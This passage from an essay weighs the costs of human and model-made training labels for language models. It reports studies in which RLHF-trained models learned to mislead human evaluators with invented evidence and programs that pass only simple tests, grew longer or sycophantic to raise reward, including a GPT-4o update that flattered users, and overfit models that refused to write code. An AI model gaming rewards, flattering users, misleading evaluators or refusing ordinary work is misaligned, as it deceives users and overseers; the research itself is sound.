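Either curve implies steeply diminishing returns to spending on comparisons. At 78 cents per comparison, going from 3,000 to 30,000 costs about 21,000 dollars and raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 0.38. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 costs about 211,000 dollars and raises it by only 0.34.

The theory also roughly predicts how much optimization a set of comparisons can support. The useful divergence grows with the logarithm of $M$, and for best-of-n the divergence is close to $\ln n - 1$. Ten times as many comparisons should therefore support between 3 and 10 times as many samples per prompt. The range reflects the gap between what Aouad and colleagues prove possible and what they prove impossible. They haven't tested the law with human labels or by training a policy. It also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, so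 it may not apply to comparisons bought as the policy improves.

### Without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the drift penalty. As the models drifted further from where they started, their win rates (judged by GPT-4) rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula above fitted the results well.

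The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO. But when the penalty was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons. If a developer had paid 15,600 dollars for 20,000 comparisons, training on the last 15,000, which cost 11,700 dollars, would have made such a model worse. A stronger penalty could have made more of the comparisons useful, but the developer would have had to know that in advance. The training statistics would not have helped, since neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking the pairs was closely related to its win rate.

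This happens because the DPO loss depends only on how much the policy favors one answer over the other. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy treats A and B equally. The policy can give each a probability of 50% or, with the same loss, reduce both to almost nothing and write answer C, which nobody has judged. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single pair of sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. The model in the last section that learned to prefer three headings to two, and ended up writing 81, seems to have failed in the same way.

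### Longer answers

The experiments so far used a model as the judge of truth, so they don't capture human mistakes. Length is the simplest case where researchers have traced a human preference from the comparisons through the reward model to the trained policy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model to the human comparisons OpenAI published from WebGPT. The raters only slightly favored longer answers, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning then lengthened the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 100 tokens to 230.

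Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the gain in score came from length. They did the same for two other datasets, one with preferences based on Stack Exchange votes and one with preferences generated by a language model. They also ran reinforcement learning with a reward for length alone.

| Comparisons | Average tokens, before and after | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate against SFT, learned reward | Win rate against SFT, length reward |
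|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Generated | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On this evidence, a developer could have skipped the comparisons and rewarded length, which costs nothing. However, the judges were language models, which may themselves favor long answers. The length reward also did more than make answers longer. On the WebGPT questions, its answers averaged 118 tokens, yet they did better than the longest of eight SFT answers, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add real detail.

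The length bias was hard to remove. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had learned little from the human labels except to prefer longer answers.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. But all five assistants had gone through SFT as well as training on human feedback, so these tests can't show where the behavior came from.

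Sharma and colleagues examined the human preference labels for 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer was more truthful or more empathetic, then fit a regression to predict which answer the human rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. When the researchers optimized answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

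Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question the idea that raters generally teach models to flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. They had a language model grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

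| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In most pairs from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement involved true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the differences between datasets partly reflect who the raters were and what they were asked to do. Chatbot Arena's voters pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. The researchers also found that adding a user profile to the prompt increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 finished models, so some sycophancy doesn't come from the training labels.

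This weakens the simplest account, but a small preference in the labels can still have a large effect on the policy. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is close to the 60% in the example about confident answers, where training turned a mild preference into a near certainty. The real effect should be smaller because reward models also learn to favor true answers, which is presumably why Sharma and colleagues saw mixed results. The difference between sources of comparisons is more useful to a buyer. On the claims where agreement does the most harm, people strongly favored it in one dataset and slightly disfavored it in another.

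OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

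This case shows why cheap feedback can be a poor way to save money. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the ratings cost almost nothing. But the trial meant to catch problems relied on approval from the same kind of people, and it missed what a few experts noticed. The evidence is limited, since a thumbs-up isn't a comparison and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of these ratings from that of the other changes.

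### Convincing wrong answers

The most worrying possibility is that training makes wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They first trained 7-billion-parameter models on demonstrations, then trained them further with PPO.

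The experiments used three rewards. Two were for answering questions, one from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons and the other from a reward model trained on human evaluations made without a time limit. The third, for writing programs, was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests of their own. Afterward, 35 experienced readers had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge each program.

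| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 47% to 70% | 41% to 48% |
| Questions, untimed evaluations | +6.0 | 41% to 65% | 43% to 59% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 30% to 48% | 31% to 46% |

The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. Wen and colleagues found that most evaluators got worse at judging them, so a few gullible ones can't explain the result. Neither can less effort, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the newer ones. The trained model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official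 ones. The earlier model's program was more readable and passed 58% of the official tests, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

The study covered only two tasks, used models that are small by current standards, and didn't test DPO. But its results imply that money spent on more labels after training can buy much less information. By the information formula used earlier, a judgment of a program carried about 0.10 bits before training, when evaluators were wrong 31% of the time, and about 0.005 bits after, when they were wrong 46% of the time. The developer would need about 19 judgments after training to learn as much as from one before. On the questions with the second reward, evaluators did worse than guessing, so more of their labels would have trained the policy in the wrong direction.

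### Is the label to blame?

Someone who favors comparisons could reply that these faults come from how hard developers optimize, not from the kind of label. No human comparisons went into the reward for the programs in Wen and colleagues' study. Demonstrations can also be exploited if a developer turns them into a score, as ROUGE does by measuring a text's word overlap with them. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which a model trained to raise its ROUGE score wrote barely readable summaries. Gao and colleagues also expect overoptimization against discriminators, models trained to distinguish between kinds of examples, such as human-written answers and a policy's.

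Comparisons also do little damage when a developer uses them only to filter the policy's answers. By the earlier bound on best-of-n, a trick that the policy uses in 1% of its answers can appear in at most 4% of the selected answers when $n = 4$, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. A developer could also fine-tune on the preferred answers alone, which gives the model a fixed target again.

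The reply is right about the mechanism, but strong optimization is only part of the cause. When Wen and colleagues used the same kind of training but rewarded true correctness, the model misled evaluators far less often and got more answers right. Damage requires both an inaccurate score and training that optimizes for it. Using comparisons doesn't have to involve both, but preference optimization usually does.

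Weak optimization also loses some of the benefit of comparisons. In the invented example, best-of-4 achieves 64% of the highest possible gain. Fine-tuning on preferred answers discards the information in the rejected ones, which still helped in the experiments on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 after imitation had stopped working. A developer who optimizes weakly to avoid exploitation should therefore expect less improvement per dollar from comparisons, while demonstrations keep their full value under SFT.

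### What the remedies cost

The usual protection, which needs no labels, is to penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, since true quality at a given drift was no better with it than without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty for the WebGPT model, its answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120 but won only 45% of the time against answers from normal training.

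A developer can't find the peak from the penalty, early stopping or the reward model's score, so somebody has to judge the policy's answers. A win rate based on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing five versions of the policy at that precision takes 5,000 comparisons, which adds a quarter to the labeling cost if the developer bought 20,000 for training. The GPT-4o case suggests that these judges should not be the people who supplied the training labels, which may raise the cost further.

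Fresh comparisons can correct the reward model where the policy has drifted to. Gao and colleagues derive what this might gain. If a developer splits the same total drift into $k$ rounds, with a new and equally good reward model for each, the true score rises by

$$b_{\text{RL}}\, d \ln k.$$

With the earlier coefficients, two rounds would raise the peak from 0.90 to 1.52. That is probably too optimistic, because the formula for reinforcement learning is unreliable at small distances, and shorter rounds rely more on that range. Keeping the second reward model as good as the first may also take as many new comparisons as the first round did, which would double the labeling cost. The new labels also correct only the reward model's errors. If the same raters find the policy's wrong answers convincing, they will favor those answers again in the new comparisons.

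Better raters can address that problem, but not always. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $1.50 for each judgment of an answer and $3 if it was correct, which came to $30 to $60 an hour, and the trained policy still fooled them. One reward was based on evaluations with no time limit, and the policy learned to exploit it too. If experts also write the demonstrations, their wages raise the prices of both demonstrations and comparisons and leave the cost ratio unchanged. The ratio of demonstration cost to comparison cost falls when ordinary writers can produce a good answer but only an expert can spot a bad one that looks convincing.

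The table shows how the remedies would affect the cost ratio in the book task, where a demonstration took 6.5 minutes. It assumes three comparisons per passage and one test comparison for every four used in training.

| What the developer pays for | Minutes per training comparison | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons only | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Test comparisons as well | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Twice as long to judge each pair | 3.8 | 1.7 |
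| Test comparisons and longer judging | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Both, and a second round that replaces the first | 9.6 | 0.7 |

Paying a reviewer to check each demonstration would bring its total time to at least 9 minutes and raise the last two ratios to at least 1.9 and 0.9. The estimate in the final row is also pessimistic about comparisons, because old ones usually keep some of their value.

Having labelers spend longer on each comparison may be worth the extra money. If it raised the share of correct choices from 75% to 85%, each comparison would carry twice as much information for about 1.6 times the price. Test comparisons and replacement rounds have no such benefit for training, so they only add to the price.

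In the book experiment, after 5,000 demonstrations, one comparison improved the model about as much as one more demonstration. Comparisons were therefore worth buying as long as they cost less than demonstrations (a cost ratio above about 1). They would still be worth buying with the added cost of careful judging and regular checks, but probably not if the developer had to replace the whole set of comparisons every time the policy improved.

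## Reusing labels and buying them from models

The choice between demonstrations and comparisons is less strict than the budget equation implies. A developer can often get both from one piece of human work, and can buy either from a language model for a few cents or less.

### Two labels from one piece of work

The simplest way to reuse a comparison is to treat the preferred answer as a demonstration, as Banerjee and colleagues did in *Human or Synthetic?* This costs nothing extra, but the demonstration is only the better of two existing answers. Using a prompt in both stages may also waste some of its value, as Raghavendra and colleagues noticed in their early experiments.

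Editing is a better source of both demonstrations and comparisons. A labeler who corrects a model's draft produces a demonstration (the corrected text) and a comparison (the corrected text preferred to the draft). Based on the book timings, collecting a demonstration and a grouped comparison separately takes 8.8 minutes. After reading the passage for 2.5 minutes, an editor could spend 6.3 minutes correcting the draft before editing takes longer than that, whereas writing a summary from scratch took only 4 minutes.

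Labelers who start from a model's draft may leave too much of it unchanged. But when participants in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) could start their emails from GPT-4 drafts, they often changed nearly half of the text. They chose their own email tasks and earned $30 an hour, though, so contractors on a deadline might change less.

### Pairs without a judge

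A developer who has demonstrations can also pair each one with the model's own answer to the same prompt and assume that the demonstration is better. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does this with thousands of demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues designed a version called DITTO for fewer than ten. It has four steps:

1. Run SFT briefly on the demonstrations. The resulting model is both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO.
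2. Sample several answers from the current policy for each demonstrated prompt.
3. Build batches of pairs. In 70% of them, a demonstration beats an answer from the current policy. In 20%, a demonstration beats an answer from an earlier version of the policy. In the last 10%, an answer from a later version beats one from an earlier version.
4. Train on these batches with DPO, then return to step 2.

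If $D_E$ is the set of demonstrations and $D_t$ the answers sampled in round $t$, the method assumes the ranking

$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_0.$$

Sampling ten model answers per demonstration in each of four rounds turns seven demonstrations into 280 pairs of a demonstration and a model answer, without anyone having to judge them.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on writing in a particular person's style. They took seven texts by each of 20 authors, trained a separate Mistral 7B model for each author, and asked GPT-4 which of two outputs sounded more like the author. In a second test, 16 people each supplied four demonstration emails and then judged newly generated emails without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against the others.

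| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | Participants' own emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | – |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | – | – | 46.9 |

The improvement over SFT is surprising at first, because DITTO uses no extra human information. Swamy and colleagues proved that a simplified version of pairing demonstrations with fresh samples changes the model, on average, exactly as SFT does. DITTO differs from that version in several ways, some of which mattered a lot. On the emails and blog posts, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 63.6% without the answers from earlier policies, and to 57.3% when the researchers sampled all the answers at the start. It fell to 45.8% when they updated the reference model every round, as SPIN does.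 Shaikh and colleagues suspect that this last change causes overfitting when there are so few demonstrations.

Even so, the benefit of adding demonstrations shrank quickly. Compared with one demonstration, three raised win rates by about 12% in relative terms, and seven raised them by only about 15%.

### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

To test whether ordinary comparisons could match DITTO, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and labeled 500 pairs of answers from Mistral. DPO on the 500 pairs did no better than DITTO on the four demonstrations. The researchers then ran SFT on the demonstrations before sampling the pairs, so that the answers would be closer to what that researcher wanted. Matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 comparisons.

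By these figures, a demonstration was worth more than 125 comparisons, far above any human cost ratio in the book task. At an assumed 30 seconds each, the 500 comparisons would take over four hours. But the figures come from one person, who helped develop the method, and each win rate is based on only 20 pairs, so its standard error is about 11 points. The task also suits demonstrations unusually well, because Mistral rarely writes like a particular person, so a labeler comparing its answers mostly chooses between two texts in the wrong style.

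Mistral had also learned to follow instructions before DITTO was applied. When the researchers started from the base version, SFT and prompting with examples each won only about 10% of the time against DITTO on the instruction-tuned model. They suspect that a handful of demonstrations can't teach a base model both to follow instructions and to write in someone's style. DITTO therefore adapts an instruction-tuned model cheaply, but its four demonstrations don't replace the labels used to train that model.

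### Which exploits remain

DITTO removes the errors raters make when choosing between two answers, because it always ranks a demonstration above an answer from the policy. A false answer therefore can't beat a demonstration by being convincing. Raters' preferences for length or agreement don't affect the comparisons either, except where the writers' demonstrations reflect those preferences.

Fresh sampling should also limit the runaway effect that DPO had on section headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. Suppose the demonstrations have three headings each and the policy writes six. Training on the pairs pushes the number down. If it falls to one, the next round of pairs will include answers with too few headings, and training will push the number back up. A fixed set of pairs doesn't provide this correction. Shaikh and colleagues didn't test this effect directly, but it would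 help explain why sampling only at the start worked so badly.

Performance also got worse after more than six rounds, probably from overfitting. The trained models lost unrelated skills and often refused to write programs, with answers such as "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the added weights for requests outside the demonstrated task solved this, but it requires someone to decide which requests those are.

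Mistakes in demonstrations may do more damage under DITTO than under SFT. If a writer gets a fact wrong and the policy gets it right, DITTO trains the policy to avoid the correct answer. The tests measured style and preference, so they wouldn't have detected this.

Shaikh and colleagues do prove that the method can produce a model better than its demonstrators. Let $J$ be the penalized objective from the first section, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. The model's average reward is

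$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] = J(\pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The model beats the writer whenever this exceeds the average reward of the demonstrations. For that to happen, the writer must be some way below the best policy and the model must get close to it. A developer can't check whether these conditions hold, because nobody knows the true reward. Once the model is better than the writer, the pairs start to rank the two in the wrong order, so the developer still needs someone to judge responses to push a model well past its writers.

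### Model-made labels

Developers can also buy labels from another model. The GPT-4o labels that Raghavendra and colleagues used for math cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. The planning figures for human labels in the book task were $2.17 and $0.78, about 940 and 710 times as much. Demonstrations cost 2.1 times as much as comparisons from GPT-4o and 2.8 times as much from people, but this ratio barely matters at GPT-4o's prices, because 20,000 of each label would cost $68 in total. A developer can buy plenty of both and choose the split on quality alone, and the harder decision is whether to pay people at all.

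Grading criteria are just as cheap when a model writes them. *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to caption images, reports that two commercial models captioned 50,000 images for $517 and that one of them wrote grading criteria for all the images for $111. The total is 1.3 cents per image, compared with roughly $5 to $10 per image for commercial human annotation of the same images.

Banerjee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether human preference pairs are worth their higher price. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for helpfulness and for summarization, using either human pairs or model-made pairs. Human pairs cost $1.30 each, while model-made pairs cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. To make the latter, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model played a randomly chosen persona, wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and then wrote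 two candidate answers. Qwen 3 32B judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer.

| Budget | Human pairs | Model-made pairs, helpfulness | Model-made pairs, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

Judging accounted for almost all of the cost. For helpfulness, generating the text cost $16 and judging it cost $1,053, whereas with human labels a demonstration usually costs more than a comparison. The judge's individual votes agreed with the majority 92% of the time, so a single vote per pair would have produced mostly the same labels at about a twentieth of the price.

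### What the same money bought

Model-made data gave better results at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars on helpfulness and within the first hundred on summarization. After that the curves flattened, and some fell. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped in the middle of a sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues recommend watching that share as a simple warning sign, since measuring it requires no judge.

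Models trained on up to $1,000 of human helpfulness data stayed close to their starting scores. With $13,000 of data from HelpSteer3, the best human source, Llama and Qwen scored higher than their peaks with model-made data, but Olmo did not. On summarization, human data never matched the best results from model-made data. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with model-made data. Qwen reached 53% with $15,600 of human data, well below its peak with model-made data.

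Combining human and model-made pairs didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on model-made ones. In nearly every case, the average result was worse than with the better source alone, and Llama's summarization win rates of 52% to 56% were worse than with either source alone. However, the 95% split bought 9,500 human pairs and 63,700 model-made ones, so people supplied only 13% of the examples.

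The price of a human comparison is uncertain, but not enough to change the ranking at small budgets. The curves looked much the same at prices from $1.00 to $1.60. Even at the 33 to 39 cents per comparison estimated earlier for four-turn conversations, 10,000 human pairs would cost at least $3,300.

### How far to trust the result

The training settings put small human datasets at a disadvantage. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 16. With 76 human examples, this meant about 10 updates to the model in each stage, compared with about 1,200 for the $100 set of model-made helpfulness pairs. InstructGPT's SFT model was trained for 16 passes. More passes over 769 human pairs might have helped and would have cost almost nothing, so the weak human results up to $1,000 may be partly due to too little training.

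The human and model-made sets for helpfulness contain nearly the same number of examples, but the human set cost $13,000 and the model-made set cost $100. With Llama and Qwen, the human examples produced the better model, though the improvement was not proportional to the 130-fold difference in cost.

The summarization result may also have a simpler explanation than the quality of human judgment, which is that the summaries came from different sources. The human pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 project, so people were choosing between summaries by much older models and Reddit users. A 2024 model wrote the summaries in the model-made pairs. Since the preferred answers were also used as demonstrations, the two groups of models learned to imitate very different text. To isolate the effect of the judgments, people would have to label the same pairs that Qwen 3 labeled.

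Finally, a model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did the scoring by comparing each trained model's answer with a reference answer. It may favor the same kinds of answers as the model that labeled the training pairs, but it agreed with the two researchers who checked its judgments about as often as they agreed with each other. On helpfulness, it agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, the rates were 78% and 66% with the researchers and 60% between them. A general preference for long answers can't explain the result, because models trained on model-made data wrote shorter answers. But the judge was instructed to mark down long or repetitive summaries, which could have favored those models.

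For routine helpfulness and summarization, a developer should still probably spend the first few hundred dollars on model-made pairs. The experiment used generators and judges that are small by 2026 standards, and better ones might raise the limit on performance. It doesn't show what happens with tasks that the labeling model does badly, and it didn't include demonstrations that people wrote for the purpose.

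Despite the mixing result, a few human labels may still be useful to a developer who has many model-made ones. Banerjee and colleagues pooled the two kinds and trained on them without distinguishing between them. In the theory by Dong and colleagues, human-provided values instead correct errors in AI predictions, and some of these values are always necessary. Similarly, a developer could have people relabel a random sample of model-labeled pairs to find out where the labeling model makes errors.

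### Expert comparisons

Money for human labeling is presumably best spent on work that models can't yet judge well, and law seems to be an example. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers assessed answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write the answers at three levels of quality. GPT-5.4 and the lawyers ranked these levels quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.38 when both compared answers in pairs. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 reached 0.61 with the lawyers. A developer who replaced the lawyers with either model would get somewhat different judgments.

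The lawyers compared answers in pairs for some tasks. For others, they scored each answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, and rubric scores took 4.7. Comparisons also ranked the answer intended to be better first 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores. At $125 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues assign to some of the lawyers' time, a comparison would cost $4.00 and a rubric score $9.85.

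Much of that accuracy may be a preference for length. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones and asked lawyers to compare again. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part of the advantage, the lawyers would have picked the intended answer about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the rubric scores did. That estimate may be too harsh, since a legal memo may need to be long to be thorough and the researchers didn't apply the same correction to the rubric scores. But a policy trained on these comparisons could easily learn to make memos longer without improving them.

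### Written criteria

In training, experts write the rubric once, and a model then checks every new answer against it. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. The reward was the fraction of criteria an answer met, as judged by GPT-5-mini. An answer that met 28 of 30 criteria therefore scored 0.93 and one that met 15 scored 0.5, while a comparison would record only that the first was better.

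On new prompts of the same kind, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Scores also rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, two tests of instruction following that other groups built. These two results are more convincing than the first, because the model could have learned the habits of the experts who wrote the training criteria.

Good criteria need careful definition and testing. When experts at Surge AI asked for a poem that avoided alliteration, the grading model flagged the phrase "his heart", so they had to define what they meant by alliteration. For each criterion, they also edited an answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the grader's verdict changed too. This makes the grader harder to exploit, but an answer can still meet every criterion and have a flaw that none of them covers. Similarly, Wen and colleagues'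 model learned to write programs that passed two simple tests but still failed in other ways.

People still seem to write better criteria than models. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that training on human-written rubrics beat training on a model judge's overall scores on every benchmark, and beat model-written rubrics on 7 of 9 measures. Adding criteria during training, drawn from comparisons between pairs of answers, improved the results further. Comparisons can therefore also help a developer find criteria the rubric is missing. Mehta and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found an accuracy gap of about 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics with the same grader.

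This is the best recent evidence for paying people to do something other than write or compare answers, but it doesn't show that rubrics are the best purchase. Surge AI sells expert data, the main result comes from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues give no cost per rubric. If writing, reviewing and testing a rubric took two hours, a developer could have collected about 60 comparisons in that time at the lawyers' speed. To be the better purchase, the rubric would have to improve the model more than those comparisons, or the demonstrations an expert could write in two hours, would.

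Neither *JudgmentBench* nor *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* includes that test. Yang and colleagues trained no models, and Mehta and colleagues trained none on demonstrations or comparisons. Part of the test would need no new labels, because each prompt in ComplexConstraints already has a reference answer that the experts used when writing the criteria. Running SFT on those answers would show how much of the gain could have come from demonstrations alone.
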